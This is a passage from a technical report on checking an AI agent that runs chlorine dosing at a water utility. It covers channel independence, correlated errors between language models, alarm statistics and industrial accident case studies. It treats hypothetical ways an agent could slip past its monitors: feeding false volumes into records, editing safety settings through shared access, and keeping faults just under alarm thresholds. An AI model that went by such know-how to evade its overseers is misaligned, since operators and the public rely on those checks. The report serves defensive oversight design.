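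Outcome scores also hide differences between agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code. An agent can also get the right answer after breaking a security policy. In a test of airline customer service, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the agents look much less consistent than they were. A bad outcome can therefore result from a flaw in the test, just as a bad tap sample can result from water going stale in a house's pipes.

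For safety monitoring, Kirgis and colleagues recommend designing the search to miss as few dangerous actions as possible. Events such as a deleted database are rare, so a person can check each suspected case. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, and having experts regularly inspect sample transcripts. At the utility, such an alert might trigger when the agent marks five low chlorine readings in a row as analyser faults.

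Such an alert should draw on records that the agent cannot edit, such as the SCADA command log or the pump's counter. Process monitoring also depends on someone knowing which steps are dangerous. A dose that stays at its usual level after heavy rain looks normal in the command log, so the utility has to measure the water to find the fault.

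## What makes one channel independent of another

The utility can now compare the agent's log with several measurements, including hand tests at the outlet, readings from a scale under the chlorine store and laboratory samples from customers' taps. A second channel is useful only if it still works when the first one fails. People call a channel independent for three reasons, and any one of them can apply without the other two.

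### Three senses of independence

Causal independence means the agent cannot change what a channel reports except by changing the water itself. Two channels are statistically independent if a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. Organisational independence means the people who run the channel do not also run the plant.

Suppose the utility installs a second chlorine analyser beside the first and wires it directly to a control room display. The agent has no connection to the second analyser, so it is causally independent of the agent. But the same technician calibrates both analysers with the same bottle of standard solution, labelled 0.80 mg/L chlorine. If the solution has weakened to 0.60 mg/L, the technician will adjust both analysers to show 0.80 when the water contains 0.60. Both will have the same error, and the same person is responsible for both.

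An outside firm that reviews the utility's chlorine records every month is organisationally independent, but if it works from the historian, its data will include every analyser error and every reading that the agent has replaced with an estimate.

A hand test can be statistically independent without being independent in the other two senses. Its errors come from old chemicals or poor light, which have nothing to do with the analyser's electronics. But the plant's own technician does the test and types the result into a form that the agent files. The errors stay unrelated only as long as the agent doesn't alter the results, so a year of unrelated errors doesn't guarantee that the next year's will be unrelated too.

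When the utility checks its agent, causal and statistical independence matter directly, while separate staff help mainly by protecting both. A separate team is less likely to share a bottle of calibration solution or give the agent a password. It also has less reason to explain away a bad result, though this depends partly on who pays the team.

Two channels can be independent for one fault and not for another. For example, a manual chlorine test and an analyser that both sample water at a treatment plant's outlet can reveal faults in each other, but neither can detect chlorine loss in a dirty main across town.

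Redundancy, which means having more than one of something, is a much weaker property than independence. Two identical analysers protect the utility if one breaks, but not if an air bubble blocks the sample pipe that feeds both.

### How often two channels miss the same fault

Suppose two channels each miss 10% of real faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, the figure is higher. Let p be the chance that each channel misses a fault, and r the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The covariance of the two misses is P(both miss) − p², and the variance of each is p(1 − p). The correlation is the first divided by the second, so:

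P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the probability that both channels miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.037, or 3.7%. This fairly modest correlation nearly quadruples the probability from the 1% expected if the channels were independent. When the first channel misses a fault, the second also misses it 37% of the time instead of 10%.

A less accurate second channel can therefore be more useful than a better one if it is independent of the first. Suppose the first analyser misses 10% of faults. Adding a second analyser that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, leaves 3.7% of faults undetected. Adding an independent check that misses 30% leaves 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. Better instruments don't fully make up for correlation. If the utility halves the miss rate of both analysers to 5% but the correlation stays at 0.3, together they still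 miss 1.7%, compared with 1% for two independent channels that each miss 10%.

Misses can be correlated even if the channels share no equipment or staff, because some faults are harder to detect than others. Suppose 80% of faults are sudden drops in chlorine, and each channel misses 2% of them. The other 20% are slow declines, and each channel misses 42% of those, so each channel misses 10% of faults overall. Even if the misses are independent within each type of fault, both channels miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.6% of all faults, almost the same share as with a correlation of 0.3.

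The utility can reverse this effect by choosing a second channel that is good at detecting the faults the first tends to miss. Suppose the second channel misses 12% of sudden drops but only 2% of slow declines, as a weekly weighing of the chlorine store might. It still misses 10% of faults overall, but the two channels together miss only 0.36%. They miss fewer faults than two independent channels would, because each is better at detecting the faults that the other is more likely to miss.

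### Common causes and the beta factor

In a common-cause failure, one event or flaw disables several channels at once, like the weak calibration solution. Reliability engineers describe the problem with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its partner. If each of two sensors has a chance p of having failed without anyone noticing, the chance that both have is roughly:

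P(both failed) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For p = 1%, two independent sensors would both be out of action 0.01% of the time. This rises to 0.07% with β = 6% and 0.16% with β = 15%. Almost all of these last two figures comes from the first term, βp. Adding a third sensor of the same kind barely helps if the common cause disables it too. When failures are rare, β is close to the correlation r in the earlier formula.

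Engineers appear to have underestimated β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated it from operating experience in the petroleum industry. Lundteigen (2016) reproduces their figures for 1,746 process transmitters, which report level, pressure, temperature and flow. The transmitters had 112 dangerous undetected failures, of which 32 (29%) were common-cause. The researchers used expert judgement to settle on a β of 15%, compared with 6% in a 2013 handbook. Their suggested value was more than double the handbook's for all seven types of equipment listed. SINTEF, the Norwegian institute behind the study, has since updated the values again using more data.

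### Buncefield and Texas City

Two accidents in 2005 show how separate instruments can fail together. On the night of December 10, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. Three alarms, each set at a different height, relied on the same automatic level gauge. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' report on the causes, the gauge stuck at 03:05 while the tank continued to fill. Its reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so no alarm sounded.

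The tank also had a separate high-level switch that should have closed the valves and sounded a final alarm. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The supplier had not explained this, and the installer's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they left it off, and the switch didn't work. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

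Tank 912 had four alarms but only two channels, the gauge and the switch. These were physically separate and failed for different technical reasons, but they were under the same management. The contractor that installed the switch also maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and the depot had no effective system for logging faults. The Competent Authority points out that each instrument's weakness increased reliance on the other. When the gauge was unreliable, staff depended more on the switch, which was often inoperable.

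Flow readings for the pipeline delivering the petrol could have exposed the stuck gauge, but the supervisors had no access to them. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm if the level and the filling data disagreed, which is the same kind of check as weighing the utility's chlorine.

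Nine months earlier, at BP's refinery in Texas City, operators had overfilled a tower during a start-up. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* reports that the liquid rose for three hours to 15 times its normal level. A faulty level indicator misled the operators, and a separate high-level alarm failed to activate. The start-up procedure required staff to check the key instruments first, but they hadn't. A proper check might have caught both faults, so skipping it acted as a common cause. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

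### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industries, treats a plant's defences as layers. These include the control system, alarms that an operator responds to, automatic safety systems that can shut the plant down, and mechanical devices such as relief valves. The standard is stricter than a monitoring channel needs, because a protection layer has to act as well as observe, but its rules on independence apply well to both.

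The first edition of the standard (IEC, 2003) requires designers to assess whether common-cause failures are unlikely enough, both between layers and between each layer and the control system. They must consider how independent, diverse and physically separate the layers are. They must also look for shared causes, for example whether the same material could plug both a relief valve and a sensor. The assessment can be qualitative, so a plant can comply without calculating r or β.

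The standard also limits how much protection designers can assume an ordinary control system provides. They must assume a risk reduction factor below 10, meaning that the system fails to stop more than one in ten of the dangerous events it faces. One reason is that the control system may itself have caused the event. The standard allows control and safety functions to share a device only in some cases. If a shared sensor's failure would both upset the process and disable the protection against that upset, designers must show that the overall risk is acceptable.

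According to IEC, a safety function is adequately independent if neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor programming access to them can cause it to fail dangerously. The condition about access is the most relevant to an AI agent. By this test, a safety function is not independent if the utility's agent has access that would let it change a safety setting, even if it has never done so.

The second edition keeps much of this. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says the control system can count at most twice in any one accident scenario. It also points out that a control system's hot standby, a spare that takes over when the main unit fails, doesn't count as redundancy. A standby controller with the same program would apply the same wrong scale to the chlorine signal.

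Plants are nevertheless integrating their control and safety systems more often, according to *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from the 61508 Association, an industry group. It describes complete physical separation as a legacy concept. Integrated systems typically keep separate controllers but share a network, and sometimes the workstation engineers use to program both. The Association warns that cyber security risks grow with integration and that the same team may end up designing, changing and maintaining both systems. It recommends separate documents, procedures and preferably engineers. This organisational independence supports the other two kinds.

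In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders used a network connection to reach the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malicious software on them. These controllers were separate from the ones that ran the plant and were meant to shut it down in an emergency. The separation protected against ordinary breakdowns, but not against someone who could reprogram the safety controllers. The attack was discovered because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. An AI agent with access to a shared engineering workstation would be in much the same position as the intruders, whatever its intentions.

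The utility can apply these ideas by listing what each pair of its channels shares:

| Pair of channels | What they share | A fault both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two outlet analysers | Sample pipe, calibration solution and technician | A weak calibration solution |
| Outlet analyser and hand test | The place where they take water | Chlorine lost in the pipes across town |
| Hand tests and tap samples | The technician's working hours | A low dose every night |
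| Agent's log and chlorine scale | The volume of water, if the agent supplies it | A low dose hidden by a false volume |
| Agent and a second language model | The historian, and perhaps similar training | A controller that doubles the chlorine reading |

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

The last pair in the table raises a harder problem, because two pieces of software can have the same flaw even if nobody copied it. Some safety-critical systems use N-version programming, in which different people write programs from the same specification and the system compares their results. Swedish State Railways, for example, used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. The method assumes that the programs will rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

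In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

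Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 127 inputs with joint failures.

In the same counts, a single program failed on an average of 702 of the million inputs, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. A second program would therefore have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures. If failures had been independent, a pair would have failed together on an average of only 0.4 inputs, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk of both failing together by a factor of about 36.

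Roughly half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. The specification caused neither mistake. Using programs from two universities didn't help much either, since the common faults in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both.

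The experiment covered one task, with programs of about 1,000 lines at most, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the student with the most experience of real-time programming wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misstated what they did. They had concluded that a system built this way may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independence, not that the method was useless, and their numbers support that conclusion well.

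### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it much cheaper to produce a second version of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with generating many programs from one specification. A water utility could just as easily pay for a second model to review the first one's dosing decisions. The value of that review depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

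In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, using more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

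Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common. Buying from two companies only partly solves this problem. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. This suggests that better models may not solve the problem of shared errors, though they do make fewer errors overall.

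*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) shows the same pattern. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. The voting rule matters for alarms too, but no rule can detect an error that every model makes.

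The same problem appears when models make numerical forecasts instead of answering multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares 568 predictions each from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If the models are equally accurate, averaging n forecasts whose errors correlate at ρ is equivalent to averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Three models with an average correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1.

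These results mean that a checking model may catch a smaller share of real mistakes than its test scores suggest. Suppose the utility's agent makes 36 bad dosing decisions in a month, and the checker caught 90% of the mistakes that engineers invented to test it. If its misses were unrelated to the agent's misconceptions, about four bad decisions would get through. But the agent's real mistakes already looked right to one language model, so they may look right to the checker too. If the checker shares the misconception behind half of them, at least 18 get through. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. As a result, it overrated weaker models, in some cases especially those from its own company.

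Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence, but disagreement is still well worth investigating. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a grader's errors against known answers for each pair of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable measure: of the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. The utility could calculate this from past hours for which a hand test has established the correct answer. If at least one model misjudged the chlorine in 50 of those hours, and both made the same misjudgement in 20 of them, the score is 0.4.

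Checking an agent's work is a different task from answering exam questions or making forecasts, and it may be easier. Yang and colleagues' detector caught most of the coding agents' unfaithful claims because it had transcripts to check them against. The data a checker receives probably matter more than which company made the checker. A short conventional program could multiply dose by volume and compare the result with the chlorine scale's reading. It could catch a false dose figure that a second model would accept from the historian, and it is unlikely to share a language model's misconceptions.

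### Estimating what both channels missed

If two channels are independent, the utility can estimate how much both have missed by using capture-recapture, the overlap method from epidemiology. The name comes from biologists, who count animals by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that over a year, hand tests at the utility found 40 incidents of low chlorine and tap samples found 30, with 12 incidents in both sets. The hand tests thus found 12 of the 30 incidents in the tap samples, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all incidents, and that came to 40, there must have been about 100:

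N = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two channels together found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so they missed about 42 of the estimated 100. Because the overlap is only 12, this estimate is imprecise, and a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the total at roughly 65 to 130. The method also depends on matching incidents correctly. If staff fail to match three of the 12 shared incidents, the overlap falls to nine and the estimated total rises to 133.

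Dependence between the channels can cause a much larger error. The technician does both kinds of test during working hours, so both are likely to find daytime incidents and miss those at night. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, and the estimated total too low. The formula for joint misses, adapted to channels with different detection rates, gives the total that would produce the same counts of 40, 30 and 12 at each level of correlation:

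| Correlation between the channels | Total incidents | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 86 | 28 |
| 0 | 100 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 126 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 189 | 131 |
| 0.3 | 520 | 462 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the estimate of missed incidents rises from 42 to 462, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 0.35. The counts are the same in every row, so the utility cannot use them to determine which correlation applies. When the channels probably share some blind spots, it is safest to treat the simple estimate as a minimum.

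A negative correlation makes the estimate too high. For example, if the technician skips the hand test whenever the laboratory has already reported a problem, the two channels overlap less. Adding a third channel, such as a recorder that measures chlorine at night, would help show whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the recorder finds many incidents that both of the others missed, the first two share a blind spot.

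The utility could also measure the dependence directly by creating harmless faults. For example, it could lower the outlet chlorine from 0.80 to 0.65 mg/L for a few hours at random times, provided the water stays within legal limits, and record which channels notice. Because it would know about every fault it created, it could count how many both channels missed. A reliable measurement takes many faults, however. If each channel misses 10%, 50 faults would produce an average of 0.5 joint misses if the channels were independent and 1.9 if their misses had a correlation of 0.3, which is too small a difference to rely on. With 500 faults, the averages would be 5 and 18.5.

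The better two channels are, the harder it is to confirm that they are independent. If each missed only 1% of faults, independent channels would both miss one fault in 10,000, and the utility could never plant enough faults to confirm that rate. Butler and Finelli make the same argument about software that must almost never fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at that level of reliability, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak to take it for granted. A utility that multiplies two small miss rates and reports one in 10,000 is therefore reporting a figure it cannot test.

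## False alarms and alarm thresholds

Each added channel makes it less likely that a fault goes undetected, but it also raises some alarms when nothing is wrong. How useful a channel's alarms are depends on its sensitivity (the share of faults it detects) and its false-alarm rate (the share of fault-free checks in which it raises an alarm). A supplier can measure both on a test bench. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real, also depends on how often faults happen at the plant.

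### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the utility checks its water once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, and two real faults occur that year, each visible in only one check. A channel with 80% sensitivity detects an average of 1.6 of them (2 × 0.8). If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it also raises about 8.8 false alarms (8,758 × 0.001). Its PPV is therefore about 15% (1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 8.8)).

In general, if f is the share of checks with a real fault, s the sensitivity and a the false-alarm rate:

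PPV = s × f ÷ (s × f + a × (1 − f))

Perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV, the share of alarms that are real, only to 19%, because the 8.8 false alarms would remain. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.018%. The same channel would have a PPV of 65% at a plant with 20 faults a year. As the agent gets better at its job and faults become rarer, a larger share of alarms is false, and operators have more reason to stop believing them. CISA and its partners advise operators to learn how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones.

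### Voting between channels

The utility could combine three such channels, for example an analyser at the outlet, another in the town and a scale under the chlorine cylinder in use. If their errors are independent, the choice of rule makes a huge difference:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Real faults detected (of 2) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 8.8 | 1.6 | 15% |
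| Any of three | 26 | 2.0 | 7% |
| Two of three | 0.03 | 1.8 | 99% |
| All three | 0.00001 | 1.0 | Nearly 100% |

The two-of-three rule raises few false alarms because two channels rarely raise one in the same hour. The chance that two particular channels both do so is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. With three possible pairs and 8,758 fault-free hours, that gives 0.03 false alarms a year, or one in about 38 years. Real faults usually set off at least two channels, so the rule still detects 90% of them.

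Storms can invalidate this calculation by making false alarms more likely on all three channels at once. Suppose five storms a year each last six hours, cutting the power briefly and coating the sensors with mud. During those 30 hours, each channel has a 20% chance per hour of a false alarm. It has fewer false alarms than before during the rest of the year, so its yearly total stays at 8.8 and doesn't reveal the problem. But in each stormy hour, the chance that at least two of the three channels raise a false alarm is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. The two-of-three rule now gives 3.1 false alarms a year, more than 100 times as many as before, and its PPV falls from 99% to about 36%. The estimate of 1.8 detections is also too high if the channels tend to miss the same faults.

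The operators cannot ignore alarms during storms, because heavy rain also increases how much chlorine the water needs and makes real faults more likely. A better solution would be to replace one of the three channels with one that mud and power cuts don't affect, such as a hand test.

Voting looked better in simulations of Cincinnati's contamination warning system than in practice. EPA reports that 86% of the simulated incidents the system detected set off more than one of its components, and half set off three or more. In the real data, three components raised alerts together only once, and all of those alerts were invalid. Pairs were much more common. For slow-acting germs, the simulations suggested looking for a water-quality alert followed by a health alert 8 hours to 3.7 days later. That pattern occurred 412 times in the real data, although nobody had contaminated the water. A rule that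 requires two channels to agree therefore needs a short time window. EPA concludes that a cluster of valid alerts probably points to a real problem, but operators have to investigate an alert to learn whether it is valid.

### Control charts

The utility can choose a channel's false-alarm rate by moving the limits at which the channel raises an alarm. A control chart, the standard tool of statistical process control, usually sets these limits three standard deviations above and below the average. Suppose outlet readings averaged 0.80 mg/L, with a standard deviation of 0.05 mg/L, while hand tests confirmed that the plant was working normally. The limits would then be 0.65 and 0.95 mg/L. Operators plot each new reading and investigate any that falls outside them.

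If the readings follow a normal distribution, 0.135% of them fall below the lower limit by chance, which is about 12 false alarms a year from hourly checks. When chlorine suddenly drops by 0.15 mg/L, half of the new readings fall below the limit of 0.65 mg/L, and the chart raises an alarm after two readings on average. When chlorine drops by only 0.05 mg/L, about 2.3% of readings fall below the limit, and the chart takes 44 hours on average to raise an alarm.

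A suspicious reading should not be part of the average it is compared with, because it shifts the average towards its own value and inflates the standard deviation. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested monitors on an AI agent that processes audit documents. They left out the run under test when comparing whole runs, but included the document under test when comparing documents within a run. Each run had about ten documents, and in a group of ten no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from an average that includes it. One of their timing monitors had a limit of 3.0 standard deviations, so it could hardly ever have raised an alarm, and it raised none in 220 runs.

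### Cumulative sums

A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive readings. For low chlorine, the utility takes the shortfall of each reading from the target of 0.80, subtracts an allowance for ordinary variation and adds the result to a running total. The total never goes below zero. If xₙ is the latest reading and the allowance is 0.025, half a standard deviation, then:

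Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + (0.80 − xₙ) − 0.025)

The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, here 0.25. Suppose the agent starts to dose slightly too little:

| Hour | Reading (mg/L) | Shortfall | Shortfall minus 0.025 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.81 | −0.01 | −0.035 | 0.020 |
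| 5 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.055 | 0.120 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.135 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.065 | 0.200 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.235 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.260 |

The total crosses the limit in the tenth hour. None of the ten readings came close to 0.65, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm.

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The following figures are standard approximations for independent, normally distributed readings, and count only alarms for low chlorine:

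| Rule | False alarms a year | Average delay after a drop of 0.05 mg/L | Average delay after a drop of 0.15 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading below 0.70 | 200 | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Reading below 0.65 | 12 | 44 hours | 2 hours |
| CUSUM above 0.20 | 26 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| CUSUM above 0.25 | 9 | 10 hours | 3 hours |
| CUSUM above 0.40 | 0.5 | 16 hours | 4 hours |

For a small drop in chlorine, a CUSUM limit of 0.25 gives fewer false alarms than the three-standard-deviation chart and less than a quarter of the delay. Raising the limit to 0.40 nearly eliminates false alarms but adds six hours to the delay. The longer delay is probably acceptable for water with slightly too little chlorine, but not for water with none. The utility could therefore use the CUSUM for small drops and a simple lower limit, set well below 0.65, for a sudden collapse. Neither rule is guaranteed to detect a fault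 that an agent has learned to keep below the threshold.

Chlorine changes slowly, so one low hourly reading tends to follow another. A real plant would therefore get more false alarms than the table shows, especially from the CUSUM. The utility should test any rule on a year of past readings and count the alarms before relying on it.

### What happened in Cincinnati

Cincinnati's system kept one of the fullest alarm records for a water network. Staff investigated the alerts and classed each one as valid if it had a verified cause, such as a burst main, unusual pumping or an outbreak of disease:

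| Source of alerts | Invalid | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security sensors | 1,579 | 0 | 0% |
| Water-quality stations | 770 | 49 | 6.0% |
| Health data | 602 | 23 | 3.7% |
| Customer complaints | 466 | 12 | 2.5% |
| All | 3,417 | 84 | 2.4% |

Equipment faults caused 47% of the invalid alerts, ordinary variation in the data caused 41%, and staff not following procedures, such as by propping open an alarmed door, caused 12%. The utility repaired equipment first, then trained staff, and adjusted the alarm limits last, once it had enough data to know what was normal. Invalid alerts fell from 152 to 69 a month. Most of the improvement came from the security sensors, whose invalid alerts fell from 82 to 23. Complaint alerts fell only from 17 to 14 because almost all of them came from normal variation in the number of calls, which repairs can't remove.

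Some valid alerts come from events much like those the example utility wants to detect. On February 9, 2010, a change at Cincinnati's main treatment plant raised the chlorine in the outgoing water from 0.77 to 1.95 mg/L for about an hour and a half. A monitoring station in the network raised an alert 7.7 hours after the water left the plant. The investigator quickly found the cause in the plant's outlet readings. The example utility could do the same only if its agent could not alter those readings. It would also want an alarm at the outlet to avoid the delay.

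### Syndromic surveillance

The health data in Cincinnati came from syndromic surveillance, which tracks symptoms before doctors have diagnosed a disease. Software flagged unusual numbers of emergency calls, ambulance cases, poison-centre calls and hospital admissions. All 602 invalid health alerts came from ordinary variation. The 23 valid ones reflected real health events, such as breathing problems at the start of the allergy season and H1N1 flu in October 2009, but none was related to the water. The health data therefore had a PPV of zero for contaminated water over the two and a half years. There was no contamination to find, so this result doesn't show that the method is useless. In the simulations, the method detected 96% of the incidents that could have made people ill enough to notice.

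A low PPV is more tolerable when alarms take little time to check. *Identifying water contamination* (Haas, 2011) describes a Cincinnati health alert that officials resolved in a 15-minute conference call. The water utility reported nothing unusual in the area, and the group attributed the alert to a heat wave. After tuning, the health data produced about 15 invalid alerts a month, so the calls would total less than four hours a month if each alert needed one of 15 minutes.

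### BioWatch

BioWatch, a US programme that samples city air for signs of a biological attack, had a much lower false-alarm rate, but each alarm had more serious consequences. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started it in 2003. About 600 collectors in more than 30 cities draw air through filters, and laboratories test the filters for genetic material from dangerous germs. If the first test is positive, the laboratory runs several more that look for other genetic signatures of the same germ, and it declares an alarm only if these are positive too.

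BioWatch raised 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, and investigators linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Biosurveillance* (2015). If 600 collectors had each produced one filter a day throughout, laboratories would have tested about 2.6 million filters, with roughly one alarm per 18,000. The true rate was somewhat higher because the network was smaller at first. Even at such a low rate, all the alarms are false if no attack ever happens.

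Most of the alarms came from harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to look for these relatives, so nobody knew how common they were. The follow-up tests examined the same filter as the first test, and for years they came from the same set of tests. Repeating a measurement this way can reveal a laboratory accident but not a mistake that both tests share.

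Homeland Security officials argued that these were not false positives, because the system had detected something in the air (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds*, 2015). That describes the laboratory work fairly, but it is a poor defence of an alarm meant to warn of an attack. In 2005, officials in Washington considered closing the National Mall after one alarm, but decided to disregard it. Health authorities also disregarded other BioWatch alarms, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. The example utility should decide in advance which fault each alarm indicates, since otherwise a supplier could count any odd reading as a success.

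DHS changed the tests to reduce these alarms. The laboratories use PCR, the DNA-copying technique also used in wastewater monitoring. More rounds of copying make the test more sensitive, but also more likely to copy DNA from other organisms. In 2011 BioWatch adopted a stricter cutoff, and by December 2012 it had added tests designed to tell the tularemia bacterium from its relatives. There were no alarms from then until the end of 2014. GAO considers this consistent with better tests but not proof that they were the cause, because the yearly number of alarms had varied widely before for unknown reasons.

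The silence is also hard to interpret because GAO found that DHS lacked reliable information about BioWatch's ability to detect an attack. DHS could not release live germs in a city, so it relied on test chambers and harmless substitutes. Missed attacks are invisible until people fall ill, so an organisation under pressure may reduce false alarms without noticing that its system now misses more attacks. The example utility can avoid this by planting harmless faults and checking after each threshold change that its channels still detect them.

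### Alarm overload

Too many alarms can also make operators worse at their jobs. According to the President's Commission, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors from AI systems could distract operators, add to their mental load and lead to further mistakes or unnecessary shutdowns.

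A flood of alarms often has a single cause. If the pump that feeds the utility's chlorine analyser stops, the operators might get separate alarms for low sample flow, low chlorine and a mismatch with the agent's log. Software can group these under the earliest alarm, as long as it keeps the others visible in case they have separate causes.

False alarms spread over months also do harm, because operators stop checking alarms. Suppose the utility uses the any-of-three rule and gets about 28 alarms a year, of which two are real. If operators investigate only half of them, they find about one real fault a year. With the two-of-three rule, they get about two alarms a year and can investigate both, which finds 1.8 real faults. The two-of-three rule therefore finds more real faults in practice, even though it would find fewer if operators investigated every alarm.

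### Ranking alarms by severity

Operators can also reduce the load by ranking alarms according to the harm they may indicate. Boston and colleagues adapted a US military safety standard to sort failures of AI agents into four levels. A catastrophic failure stops the automated work immediately. A critical failure requires a person to review the result before anyone relies on it. A marginal failure gets occasional checks, and software handles a negligible one.

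A test of the ranking used 220 runs of an early-stage agent processing invented audit documents. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the ranking sent only 243 of them to a person. Of those, 220 came from a flaw in the test setup, which had counted hidden computer files as documents, and the other 23 were about the agent itself.

All but 153 of the 10,210 findings that went to automatic tracking came from one monitor and reflected one defect: the agent read every document as if it were an invoice. Each finding ranked as marginal, which is reasonable for one misread document. But a defect that affects every run is surely more serious, and fixing it would have removed almost all the findings. The full method also uses a failure's frequency and extent, but the experiment used severity alone. For the utility, one low chlorine reading may be marginal, but the same reading in 36 hours of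 a month should count as critical.

Ranking also cannot help with errors that no monitor detects. Boston and colleagues planted one error in the documents of each of 100 invented companies, and the monitors behaved the same way with and without the errors. The invoice defect and a second fault in the agent had hidden any sign of them. The test involved accounts rather than equipment, and the agent was known to be faulty, so the results are weak evidence about a water plant. Fixing the faults that cause constant alarms first still seems sensible there, because they hide the others.

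### A tiered response

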